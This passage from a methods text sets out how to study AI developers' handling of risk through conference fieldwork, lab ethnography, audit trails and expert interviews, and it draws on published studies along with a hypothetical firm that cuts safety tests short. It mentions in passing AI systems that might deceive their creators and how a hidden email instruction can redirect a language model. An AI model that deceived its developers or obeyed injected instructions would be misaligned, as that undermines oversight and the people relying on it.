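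Researchers who study climate conferences divide them into three parts. The "In" is the official negotiations, the "Off" is the programme of side events, and the "Fringe" is whatever other people organise around the conference. A similar division works for NeurIPS. Authors present their papers in the In, companies set up stands and community groups hold official socials in the Off, and private parties make up the Fringe. NeurIPS (2025) announced eight official socials for that year's meeting in San Diego. A researcher who planned evenings around that list would miss the private parties, where companies often meet people they want to hire.

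The researcher's role also affects what they can learn. An ordinary attendee can go almost anywhere, but other people have no particular reason to approach them. People do approach a speaker, but they have just heard the speaker's opinions and may adjust what they say. A volunteer sees the organisers at work but may spend the day at a registration desk. Paulsen noticed that longtime volunteers at the county fairs talked easily with exhibitors because they had known many of them for years, an advantage that a first-time volunteer lacks.

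Researchers can learn about a summit without being admitted to it. Garsten and Sörbom (2016), in *Small places, big stakes*, describe going to the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos for three consecutive years without getting into the conference centre. On the first day of their 2011 visit, a guard let them go as far as a pizzeria inside the fence, where they had arranged to meet a senior manager, and watched them the whole way. Explaining why companies came, the manager said, "If you are not here, at the meeting, you do not exist." Some skiers later told them that nobody needed a badge to ride the shuttle buses, so they rode the buses and talked to participants for ten minutes at a time. The participants spoke fairly openly about why they had come and what had not gone to plan.

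Garsten and Sörbom argue that a refusal is evidence about an organisation. The Forum described itself as open and inclusive, yet it held its meeting behind a fence with armed guards. This is a fair point, but researchers who have been turned away have an obvious reason to value what they found outside. Their conversations are good evidence about why people attend and who counts as an insider, but weak evidence about what participants discussed in the closed sessions. The method also makes the usual rules on consent hard to follow. At Cape Town airport in 2015, staff asked the two researchers whether they were there for the Forum's regional meeting. The researchers nodded and boarded the participants' shuttle, although they told a fellow passenger that they were researchers.

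### How much a team can cover

A conference with 10 parallel tracks and 6 time slots a day for 4 days has 10 × 6 × 4 = 240 sessions. One observer can attend one session per slot, or at most 24. Five observers can attend at most 120 different sessions, and only if they never skip a slot and no two attend the same session.

| Arrangement | Sessions seen | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer, every slot | 24 | 10% |
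| One observer, four of the six slots each day | 16 | 7% |
| Five observers, each choosing rooms at random | about 98 | 41% |
| Five observers, two pairs and one alone | 72 | 30% |
| Five observers, always in different rooms | 120 | 50% |

A team that coordinates sees about 22 more sessions than one whose members choose at random. Working in pairs reduces coverage a good deal, but two sets of notes on the same session show how much the notes depend on who took them. A team might therefore work in pairs on the first morning, compare notes and then split up.

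Coverage matters most when an observer claims that nobody discussed a topic. Suppose speakers bring up a certain risk in five of the 240 sessions, each in a different time slot, and the programme doesn't mention it. An observer who picks rooms at random has a 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41 chance of hearing it at least once. Five observers in different rooms have a 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97 chance. A lone observer's report that a risk never came up is therefore weak evidence, even if the observer attended a session in every slot.

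Observers should choose most sessions for their relevance to the research question, but also attend a few unrelated to risk to see whether anyone raises it unprompted. Organisers often record the main talks, so observers can watch those later and spend their time at the event on poster sessions and corridor conversations, which nobody records.

Members of large teams may drift away to pursue their own interests, and anthropologists who wrote a guide to team fieldwork compared managing such teams to herding cats. Aykut and colleagues recommend a common format for notes and a fixed daily meeting, but they advise against a rigid division of labour. They cite a warning that "knowledge once divided can be hard to put together again", which applies especially when some people collect the notes and others analyse them. For example, an analyst who was not in the room may read a sarcastic remark as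 sincere.

### Following one question through the event

A researcher might want to know who decides when a safety test has run long enough, the issue that came up at Larkmere. At a talk about a new test, the researcher can hear the official version, then learn from the question period whether anyone in the audience cares how long the test takes. At a poster session, the author stands beside the work for an hour or more. The researcher can ask what the author would have tested with another month, and can listen to the author explain the same result to a student and then to a possible employer.

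At a company stand, the researcher can ask how long the company tested its latest product, though the answer may come from a salesperson who has never met the test team. Managers at a recruiting party describe the work to people they want to hire and may boast about how quickly they release new models. An engineer in the coffee queue may mention a deadline that their paper left out.

People at AI conferences may be performing for an audience in the coffee queue as well as on a panel. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre, with a front stage where people manage the impression they make and a backstage where the audience can't see them. Aykut and colleagues point out that the two stages are social spaces and need not be physically separate. A party may be backstage for two friends complaining about their employer and front stage for a manager who hopes to hire one of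 them. An engineer who tells a stranger that "nobody really tests this stuff" may be confiding a secret or trying to sound worldly. The researcher should note who was listening as well as where the conversation took place.

### What to write down about risk

Sessions are the easiest thing to count. The researcher can note which risks get a main-stage talk, which get a workshop or a poster, and which get nothing, then check these impressions against published papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) assembled 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and only 2.5% of them came from the three conferences on ethics and society. Anyone who observed only those three would see a small part of the field. The larger conferences host most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety, so the 2.5% figure does not measure the share of papers that deal with harm.

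It also matters who asks about a risk and how the speaker responds. A risk that only students raise has a different standing from one that a head of research raises. The researcher can record the questioner's employer and apparent seniority, whether the speaker answered, and whether the chair moved on.

Someone who jokes about the end of the world may be dismissing the idea or may be raising a real fear without having to defend it. The researcher should write down the joke, who laughed and what happened next, and leave the interpretation for later. Silences are harder to study because people at any conference leave almost everything unmentioned. A silence is worth recording when someone had an obvious chance to raise the subject. For example, a speaker might demonstrate an AI agent that can spend a customer's money and take six questions, none of them about what happens when the agent makes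 a mistake.

The researcher should also find out who pays for the session, the speaker's travel and the drinks. Sponsorship doesn't prove influence, but the researcher can check whether people at a company's own event talk about its products differently from people elsewhere at the conference.

Few people can write full notes while holding a conversation, so observers usually jot down a few words and expand them later. A jotting might read: "stand, 15:10, 'two weeks, give or take', laughs, looks at colleague." That evening, the researcher would add that a recruiter gave this answer when asked how long the company had tested its latest model, that the colleague then changed the subject to salaries, and that two other visitors were listening. In a separate paragraph, the researcher might guess that the colleague wanted to end the conversation, while noting that the colleague may just have been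 bored. Without this separation, the researcher may not remember a week later which part was a guess. Writing notes the same day is hard when there is a party every night, which is one reason to give up a couple of conference slots each day for writing.

### Finding people to interview

*Conference‐Based Method*, an article about interviewing elites at intergovernmental conferences, draws on more than two decades of such events. It argues that conferences give researchers access to people who are otherwise hard to interview, and that the interviews need not be about the conference's subject. A conference can also bring together many people in the same position. *Interest groups at transnational negotiation conferences* used 349 interviews with interest group representatives to study lobbying at a 2011 trade conference and a 2012 climate conference.

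People at conferences have little time, and colleagues may overhear them. It makes sense to write to them beforehand, ask for twenty minutes, and use the meeting mainly to arrange a longer interview somewhere private.

Researchers can also recruit through a conference without going to it. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) reports interviews with 27 area chairs, the researchers who oversee the review of submitted papers. The team took the names of area chairs at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from its reviewing website, then looked for email addresses on their homepages and in recent papers. Working from a list avoids depending on interviewees to recommend their friends. But it still favours people who answer emails from strangers, and it leaves out the many developers who never publish or review papers.

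### What observers of AI events have reported

Academics have done little fieldwork at AI conferences, and one of the main examples concerns who feels welcome there, not how developers handle risk. Emnet Tafesse observed NeurIPS and two smaller AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, in 2022 for *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, 2023). Tafesse combined the observations with a survey and interviews, and returned to FAccT in 2023 to check the findings with attendees. Some attendees of colour felt that others treated them as representatives of their race and overlooked their expertise. One interviewee described a panel at which the moderator singled out panellists of colour for questions about race.

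FAccT funded the study through a grant, though Tafesse and colleagues say that neither the conference nor its parent organisation had privileged access to the data. Tafesse compared the values that the conferences professed with the way people behaved at them. The same design would suit a study of risk, in which a researcher could compare a company's advertised commitment to safety with the way people behave there.

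Most other first-hand accounts come from journalists, campaigners and attendees. The journalist Alex Reisner, who covered NeurIPS 2025 for *The Atlantic*, wrote that many AI developers were thinking about the technology's most tangible problems, but that imagined problems dominated public conversation, including among the most prominent developers. Reisner gave the example of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who worried about future systems that might deceive their creators but did not mention that fake videos already affect public debate.

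Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, published on the technology site *Futurism*, summarises Reisner's article. The headline fits the famous researchers but not the many developers who, Reisner remarked, had more practical concerns. A reader who saw only the headline could easily misjudge what most people at the conference worried about. Reisner's contrast between ordinary and prominent developers is worth testing with systematic notes. The word "imagined" is a judgement about the risks themselves, which such notes cannot test. Bengio's omissions on one occasion are also poor evidence of what he thinks.

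At the same conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote that asked whether people were having the wrong nightmares about AI. When an audience member objected that problems such as chatbot addiction were already well known, Tufekci replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) puts the audience at nearly 10,000, about a third of the attendance BorisTheBrave gives. An observer should also record that the organisers gave a critic of the field's priorities such a large audience, because it shows that this kind of criticism was acceptable on the main stage, even if Tufekci was right that people rarely discussed these problems elsewhere.

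Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, also attended NeurIPS 2025 and discussed it afterwards on the podcast *ChinaTalk*. In *Overfit*, Schneider (2025) introduces the episode by saying that "we of course threw the best party". Hosts can easily see who turns up and who asks for an invitation. But Paulsen's warning about ready-made roles applies to them, because they are also competing for attention.

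Journalists may hold back to protect their access. At a dinner in Davos, a reporter told Garsten and Sörbom that the World Economic Forum checked what she wrote and that she would never publish something it disliked. She had already had to beg to get in several times. An academic who hopes for another invitation may be just as careful.

### The India summit and its predecessors

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the latest in a series of government summits that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 at the Paris summit of 2025 and 100 at Bletchley. These figures may measure different things, but no team could observe more than a small part of the Indian event.

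Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a first-hand account from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes a widespread assumption at the summit that AI systems must keep getting bigger, and a growing gulf between "the haves and the rest of us". Observers should look for assumptions like this one that nobody feels any need to defend. However, Mozilla has long promoted open source software, so it had a reason to notice signs that a few large companies dominate the industry. An observer from one of those companies might have given a different account.

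Comparing summits can reveal changes that a single visit would not. Brookings describes anti-safety narratives and enthusiasm for deregulation at the Paris summit, whereas the hosts of the Indian summit emphasised the influence of "middle powers", countries that are neither the United States nor China. Mozilla reports that people at the first summit, in Britain, treated open source AI as a security risk, while in its account of the Indian summit Mozilla itself argues that open source has to win. These differences may reflect a change of host rather than a loss of interest in safety across the AI industry, because each summit had a different host and hosts choose the theme. To learn whether developers themselves had changed, a researcher would need to follow the same companies from one summit to the next and record what their staff said at each.

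The events that are easiest to observe may often be the ones where the least gets decided. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* calls the Bletchley summit exclusive but says it came closest to getting concrete commitments from governments. Eleven members of the public observed and discussed events at the AI Fringe, a parallel programme outside the summit, and made recommendations. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that the Indian summit was too crowded, with too many agendas, and that people who want progress should work in smaller settings.

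### A keynote that the organisers wanted to change

Organisers also influence what the audience hears, sometimes at the last minute. In July 2025, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane was due to give a keynote at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU (2025) reported more than 11,000 participants at the summit and a related event that week.

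Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she submitted an abstract more than a month before her talk and slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change the slides substantially or have an informal conversation without slides. As they went through the slides together, Birhane removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes", but refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes". The organisers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds roughly ten minutes later.

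Birhane also told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the disputed slide carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not incriminate those companies in particular. She had also removed a slide that accused Meta of downloading data illegally. According to Coda Story, the organisers replied that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society. The ITU did not deny demanding cuts.

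Birhane's account is fairly strong evidence that the organisers asked for changes, because she published the original and altered slides and the ITU didn't dispute it. Their motive is less certain. Birhane concludes that the ITU wanted to protect business, and the request about logos supports this. A UN agency might also have wanted to avoid offending member states, which would explain the cuts to material about Gaza at least as well. Birhane also guesses that the organisers relented because another speaker mentioned *The New York Times*.

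Someone in the audience would have seen a critical talk and might have concluded that the summit welcomed criticism. Watching the recording would not have corrected this impression, and Birhane says its first five or six minutes are missing. An observer can guard against this mistake by comparing the published abstract with the talk and asking speakers afterwards whether anyone had requested changes. Counting speakers by affiliation also helps. By Birhane's count, 37 of the 82 speakers on the summit's main stage came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The other 37 presumably included many officials, since this was a UN event. Industry was the largest of the groups she names but did not have a majority.

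### Status, alliances and decisions made elsewhere

Status is easy to observe at a conference because people compete for it in public. In *Live from NeurIPS*, circecular describes waiting outside a party while a well-known researcher pointed out who in the crowd could come in. The writer could see through the windows that the room was nearly empty, which supports the writer's view that turning people away was part of the point. A researcher interested in risk could note whether people who work on safety get into such parties as easily as people who build the most capable models.

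Observers can also see alliances in who co-hosts a workshop, who shares a panel and whose staff attend whose dinners. They should treat public displays with some caution, though. Studies of the 2019 climate conference in Madrid found that diplomats and business representatives used side events, which could have been occasions for criticism, to advertise isolated successes. A company that presents one impressive safety test at NeurIPS may be doing the same. The presentation is good evidence of what the company wants other developers to admire, but much weaker evidence of how it tests its other products.

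Observers at conferences and summits mostly can't see the decisions made inside companies. BorisTheBrave warns that people at NeurIPS don't see the commercial side of AI, and that most of the research is half a year out of date because publishing takes time. Even official delegates to a summit can feel excluded. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, written from the Paris summit, says that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race elsewhere, in closed-door conversations.

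If Larkmere's safety engineer presented the company's email test at a conference, an observer could learn how the engineer describes it, which questions other developers ask, and whether anyone finds a ten-day test unusually long or short. The observer would probably not learn that Larkmere released its last model on the sixth day of the test. The engineer may not want to mention it in front of customers and possible employers, and nobody in the audience would know to ask.

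## Longer fieldwork in laboratories, start-ups and AI safety circles

An engineer can easily avoid mentioning a shortened test during a three-day conference, but would find that harder during a year of sitting next to an anthropologist. Ethnographers who stay for months see the same people do the same job many times, so they can tell a routine from an exception. They also notice compromises that nobody writes down because nobody regards them as compromises, and they can observe how people gradually stop talking about a problem.

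The observer at Larkmere's planning meeting heard the safety engineer say that four odd results looked like the software fault from last time. Someone who had observed the two previous releases might know whether anyone confirmed that fault. Perhaps an engineer spent two days investigating at the first release and guessed at the cause at the second, and by the third people were repeating the explanation. An observer who attended only one of the three meetings would not have seen anything careless.

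How long an observer needs to stay depends partly on how often the practice being studied occurs. Suppose a team releases a product every three months and cuts the test short in one release out of five, at random. An observer who stays three months sees one release and has a 0.20 chance of seeing a shortened test. Staying a year raises the chance to 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59, and staying two years to 1 − 0.8^8 = 0.83. In practice, shortened tests probably cluster in periods when money or staff are short, so an observer who arrives in a year without such shortages may see none.

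### The work that did not count as work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe set the pattern for this kind of study by observing people who built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to new cases. The builders interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and turned the answers into code. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports "systematic deletions" in how the builders described their own jobs. They counted designing and programming as work but tended to leave out meetings, administration and the conversations that kept the laboratory running. Interviews alone would have missed much of what they did.

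Forsythe argued that the same habit affected the builders' products. Builders who overlooked practical know-how in their own jobs also overlooked it when they questioned experts, so the programs contained mostly what experts could readily put into words. Expert systems tended to work on familiar cases and fail abruptly on others, which the builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". They saw this as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unexamined assumptions contributed to it.

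If Forsythe was right, this practice created risks, and the people involved did not notice they were doing it. She could observe the habit directly, but she had to infer that it led to the failures. Narrow rules could also explain them, since a program with rules about only one subject will fail outside it however well its builders interview people. A stronger test would compare two systems built for the same task, one from interviews alone and one from interviews plus several weeks of watching the specialist at work.

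### What later fieldworkers saw

Later fieldworkers have mostly studied how people build AI and how they gain authority for it, so their findings usually concern the work surrounding a risk. Vlad Schüler-Costa spent 12 months as a participant observer in a British laboratory where scientists used AI and robots to automate microbiology experiments. *What could an anthropologist of computing do* discusses how an anthropologist who had never studied scientists gradually negotiated a place among them, rather than how the laboratory handled safety, which would interest anyone worried about the misuse of biology. Other fieldworkers should allow for this process, because a year in a laboratory yields much less than a year of useful observation if they spend the first months learning what people are talking about.

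In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) observed and interviewed scientists in several computer vision laboratories, which develop systems that recognise what is in an image. A large part of the scientists' daily work was joining separate components into a model that runs, which Engdahl calls "pipeline welding". The scientists could not fully explain how the finished models worked and made sense of them by discussing them.

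Engdahl also studied how researchers built a benchmark dataset, a shared collection of examples for testing AI systems. They needed standards for which activities to record and how to label them, which held up only because people did a lot of less visible work to keep everyone cooperating. Small compromises at this stage can matter for safety, since a flaw in a benchmark affects every developer who later relies on it. Another part of the dissertation follows scientists who adapted models trained elsewhere to local uses, much as Larkmere does. Engdahl therefore observed several points where a hazard could enter a system, but studied how the work gets done and did not ask whether any system endangered anyone.

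Emanuel Moss's dissertation *The Objective Function* (2021) examines how machine learning acquired so much authority in fields as different as medicine and criminal justice. Moss spent nearly two years moving between an applied machine learning laboratory in New York, two data science training courses, conferences and online discussion boards. At a meeting in the spring of 2018, the laboratory's staff were choosing a project to show off a new technique when a senior researcher remarked that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the mathematical expression that a system learns to maximise or minimise, and the researcher meant that developers can choose whatever goal they like. Moss points out that they can then present the result as objective because a formula produced it.

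A few days at the laboratory might have been enough to hear that remark, but Moss needed longer to study how developers responded to criticism of the field. Moss concludes that they absorbed criticism into their own methods, for example by turning fairness into something they could calculate, and resisted accountability to outsiders. This finding is about who gets to define a risk, the subject of Beck's questions about "relations of definition", and only indirectly about how a risk arises.

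Moss's conclusion is hard to prove wrong because developers who ignore a critic can be seen as resisting outside accountability, and those who adopt the critic's idea can be seen as absorbing it. A fieldworker could test the conclusion by looking for cases in which an outsider stopped or changed a project against the developers' wishes. A few such cases would count against it, while many failed attempts would support it.

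### Inside a start-up

Technology companies sometimes hire anthropologists, and Forsythe asks in *Studying Those Who Study Us* what they find there. Rodney Sappington, who had trained in anthropology and data science, worked as a senior data scientist at a Silicon Valley start-up in 2014 and 2015. The company was trying to detect disease in medical images, including lumps in the lungs that might be cancer. Sappington and Serksnyte (2018) describe a meeting at the company in *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, and their account comes closer than any of the other studies to showing how a risk begins.

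A large health insurer offered the start-up money and data on billions of transactions. In return, it wanted algorithms that would rank medical practices by their likelihood of fraud, so that it could drop unnecessary audits. Everyone at the meeting could feel good about sparing doctors paperwork. Sappington asked whether the insurer could also use the algorithms to carry out more audits. An executive replied that more audits would be bad for business, but added that it was "hard to determine future uses". The start-up's chief executive shifted in his chair, and Sappington writes, "We needed the data."

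The executive then said that the insurer never audited a practice twice in one year. Sappington had worked in a surgical practice that the same insurer had audited twice the year before, without finding wrongdoing. Sappington and Serksnyte argue that the threat of more audits could lead doctors to avoid complicated patients, whose bills are more likely to contain a mistake, or to give up independent practice.

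A later interviewer would probably have heard that the company considered a project to reduce audits, whereas Sappington saw how the harmful use came up, how the executive brushed it aside, and how badly the start-up wanted the data. It was largely luck that somebody in the room knew the insurer's record. Sappington and Serksnyte say that this knowledge was central to the company's decision, but do not say what it decided. The episode therefore shows that a proposal contained a hazard, and possibly that someone averted a risk, but it does not show that any harm occurred.

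The company made such luck less likely by employing data scientists and using doctors mainly as consultants. When a colleague asked a radiologist how he recognised the uneven edges that can indicate cancer, the radiologist said that he compared the lump with others he had seen, and credited years of experience. The colleague then told the team that radiologists had "diagnostics in their head" and that the company could get the same from the images. The chief executive took this to mean that they should hire radiologists to label images. Someone present at both conversations could notice that the colleague's account left out the radiologist's experience. Forsythe had described much the same deletion two decades earlier.

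The study also shows how a subject can drop out of discussion without anyone rejecting it. At a company-wide meeting, the team's only practising doctor read out a letter from a patient whose tumour other doctors had missed. People asked a few questions, then moved abruptly into an investor meeting. Someone later suggested a committee of patients, but everybody had a different idea of who should be on it, and the plan lapsed. A few months later, the doctor brought up the incident with shock. Sappington and Serksnyte think an ethnographer who came and went would have missed these moments and formed a completely different picture of the team.

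Working there gave Sappington access that an outside researcher would struggle to get, but it also made the account harder to check. Sappington took part in the arguments, appears in a good light in the description of the insurer meeting, and published three years after the period described. A second observer might have asked the chief executive what he was thinking when he shifted in his chair. The paper recommends putting researchers with similar skills inside AI companies.

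### The AI safety community as a field site

Some fieldworkers study people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a community that spans many workplaces. It has its own web forums, funders and training programmes, and many of its members work at frontier laboratories or nearby non-profit organisations. Many also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Some effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should count heavily in decisions today.

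*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. According to Princeton CITP, the research centre where they worked, they analysed four sites: online community-building through career advice and forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A fieldworker can learn something different at each site, for instance which arguments members find convincing on a forum, or which questions funders will pay people to answer through a prize.

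Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Ahmed recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, wondering in 2022 whether the study would still matter if the community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, but the community kept growing.

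*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography that observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, all of which researchers can watch online. Ahmed had also met members of the community in person for years, at Berkeley and at AI events, and some of them said they really liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. People may be more willing to say this in conversation than on a forum. But these encounters were informal, and the public material is better evidence of how ideas circulate than of what safety employees do when a launch is close.

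According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues found that close networks and a shared vocabulary gave a fairly small group a lot of influence, including over policy. They also saw a danger that members would all come to think alike. A member might object that the researchers had made up their minds beforehand. Ahmed has called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and many of the community's fears speculative, though those comments were about the much weaker systems of the time. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that governments should turn to experts on the social aspects of AI as readily as to technical experts, "if not first".

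Members seem to have said little in direct reply to the paper. When someone posted the abstract on one of the community's forums, a reader complained that the main point was hard to find but did not dispute the argument. Academic reviewers had objected more substantially to some of the papers in the same journal issue, saying among other things that they were too negative or generalised too much about people. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that this was unfair because the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence. The editors had also asked the contributors to review one another's work. This is a little awkward for an issue that includes a paper about an insular community, since people who share a point of view may miss the same mistakes.

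Better support for the claim of insularity comes from Transformer, a publication with ties to the community. Its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that researchers, funders and laboratory employees often know, live with and date one another, and that a small circle of donors, including Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for much of the work. Members quoted in the article mostly defend the arrangement for its speed. An independent researcher recruiting for a new team says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows, and the head of one safety organisation considers even a three-month wait for conference publication too slow. Those quoted seem to accept much of the description but disagree about how much harm the insularity does.

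*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists approached tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. The paper uses ethnographic observation only for the meat case. For AI safety it relies on documents, 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism and related movements, and 15 later interviews.

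The study traces how one funder came to treat AI as a priority. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2015, the related funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, changed course after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned publicly about AI. Karnofsky concluded that no established academic field had the relevant expertise. The funder may have been right about the danger, but talking mainly to people who have already given warnings is a poor way to find out how many experts agree with them. Its grants for safety-related AI research came to over $270 million between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI. This history shows people with money helping to decide which dangers others would study, but it doesn't show anyone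 making a system more dangerous.

The interviews also revealed disagreements within what might look like a single community. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between leaders who had turned to existential risk and the rest of the movement. A graduate student had long rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral importance of future people. A computer science professor stayed out of the field partly because he expected to lose the funding that supported his students. People who share a vocabulary and funders can still disagree about what matters most, so a fieldworker should record disagreements as well as social ties.

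### Adding an observer's record to an audit

Auditors usually examine an AI system after its developers have finished it. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, gives the example of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. The auditor broke the company's fairness principle into statements such as "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and compared them with interviews and company documents. Wu objects that an auditor who works this way can miss problems the chosen principles do not cover. The auditor also arrives too late to see which alternatives the developers considered and why they chose the one they did.

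Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", in which an observer records how developers work while building a system, and an auditor later uses the record as evidence. The observer starts with what people do, before considering which ethical issues matter. At Larkmere, a trail might show that nobody checked whether a software fault caused the four odd results, which could not be learned from the minutes.

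Wu studied a non-profit organisation that was building an AI system to summarise diplomatic conferences. From October to December 2023, Wu made two trips to its AI laboratory in Belgrade, joined online meetings, examined some of the code and interviewed developers. Wu's notes separated observations from interpretations, which would be essential in an audit. Wu wanted to show how developers' personal values enter a system, which is a broader subject than how developers create a risk. The system had already been in development for about two years, so an audit trail begun that October would have missed many early choices.

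The case study shows that an observer can collect a great deal in three months, but it doesn't test whether auditors would find more faults if they had the observer's notes. A trial could give two groups of auditors the same finished system and documents, give only one group the notes, and count the confirmed faults each group finds.

An observer whose notes go to an auditor may also see less than an ordinary ethnographer. Developers who know the notes could count against them may settle difficult matters by telephone beforehand, as Larkmere's founder did with the launch date. Ethnographers also often promise not to reveal who made a decision, which an auditor may want to know. As a compromise, the observer could give auditors people's roles but not their names, though this would hide very little in a safety team of two. Somebody also has to pay for months of observation, and an observer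 paid by the developer has much the same conflict of interest as a developer who marks its own tests.

### Frontier laboratories

Moss, Schüler-Costa, Sappington and Wu all worked in places far less prominent than a frontier laboratory, and Engdahl studied computer vision, not the general-purpose models that such laboratories train. None of them offers a long, independent ethnography from inside a frontier laboratory, though someone may have done one. A researcher there might have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and studies are slow to appear. Moss published three years after the meeting that opens the dissertation, so an ethnographer who entered a frontier laboratory in 2025 might still be writing.

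Journalists have had some access. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for *MIT Technology Review* and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. She could observe little of the company's routines in three days, so most of what she learned about them had to come from what people told her.

Employees could write about their own workplaces, as Sappington did, but they might not be able to publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts, and said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company, but a study of how colleagues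 came to skip a test would likely face such a review. If companies approve favourable accounts more readily than critical ones, the published studies will make the laboratories look safer than they are.

### Less to watch in one room

Even a researcher with full access to a frontier laboratory would have to choose which part of the work to observe, because the people who collect the data, train the model, test it and connect it to a product may work for different companies on different continents. Wu quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver's description of algorithmic systems as networks with "hundreds of hands reaching into them". Forsythe could watch the builders of an expert system in their laboratory, but Wu had to combine visits with online meetings to study a single, fairly small system, and Engdahl worked at several sites.

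Fieldworkers can follow one object, such as a dataset or a test result, from one group to the next. This lets them see the handovers, where information often gets lost, but they spend less time with each group and may learn its routines less well. A team of observers could cover more places if several organisations agreed to admit them.

Automation also makes developers' work harder to observe. If an AI agent writes code overnight and an engineer approves it the next morning, an observer at the engineer's desk sees only a few minutes of reading and a click. Many of the choices that the scientists in Engdahl's study discussed with colleagues would then exist only in the agent's logs. The logs may be more complete than anyone's field notes, but they will not show whether the engineer read the code carefully or approved it in a hurry. An observer could still ask the engineer and attend the meetings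 where people choose goals and release dates.

Larkmere might one day have an agent run its email test. If the safety engineer had once told the agent to file a certain kind of odd result as a software fault, it would keep doing so at every release, even after the engineer had left the company. An observer could spend a year in the office without hearing anyone mention the problem.

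## Planning and conducting an expert interview about risk

An interviewer can ask directly about a problem that people at Larkmere never bring up themselves, but it is hard to get an answer that contains more than reassurance. Sociologists and political scientists, many of them writing in German, have debated since the early 1990s how to get such answers from people who know a process from the inside.

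### Who counts as an expert

Much of that debate starts from a definition that Michael Meuser and Ulrike Nagel proposed in 1991. According to *The problem-centred expert interview* (Döringer, 2020), they define an expert as anyone who is responsible for developing, implementing or controlling a solution, or who has privileged access to people or decisions. Larkmere's safety engineer meets the first criterion, and an assistant who takes the minutes at planning meetings meets the second. A professor who comments on AI in the newspapers may meet neither.

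According to Bührmann's *Rezension* (2004), a review of a German handbook on expert interviews, Meuser and Nagel wanted to learn about the expert's role rather than the whole person. This restriction is awkward in a study of risk because an interviewer who asks only about the role could miss, for example, that an engineer kept quiet at a meeting to protect a work visa that depended on the job.

Bogner, Littig and Menz (2014), in *Wer ist ein Experte?*, argue that researchers interview experts because experts' knowledge shapes what other people can do. They reject defining an expert as anyone with special knowledge of a social matter, since this would hide differences in power and turn every qualitative interview into an expert interview. But a strict reading of their own definition could exclude a safety engineer whose warnings nobody acts on, and a study of risk needs to include that engineer.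 Von Soest, in *Why Do We use Expert Interviews?*, includes anyone who has specialised information about a process or took part in it, which is a safer rule for studying risk.

Expert interviews use mostly the same technique as any good semi-structured interview, so critics have reasonably asked whether a method can be defined by who is interviewed. They note that nobody speaks of a "housewife interview". The literature on experts is most useful for deciding what kind of knowledge to ask for.

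### Kinds of knowledge and types of interview

Technical knowledge covers the facts and methods of a field, such as how an instruction hidden in an email can change what a language model does. Process knowledge comes from a person's position and experience, and includes knowing who sets the release date and what usually happens when a test runs late. Interpretive knowledge consists of the viewpoints and rules of thumb that guide a person's decisions, which the person has often never put into words.

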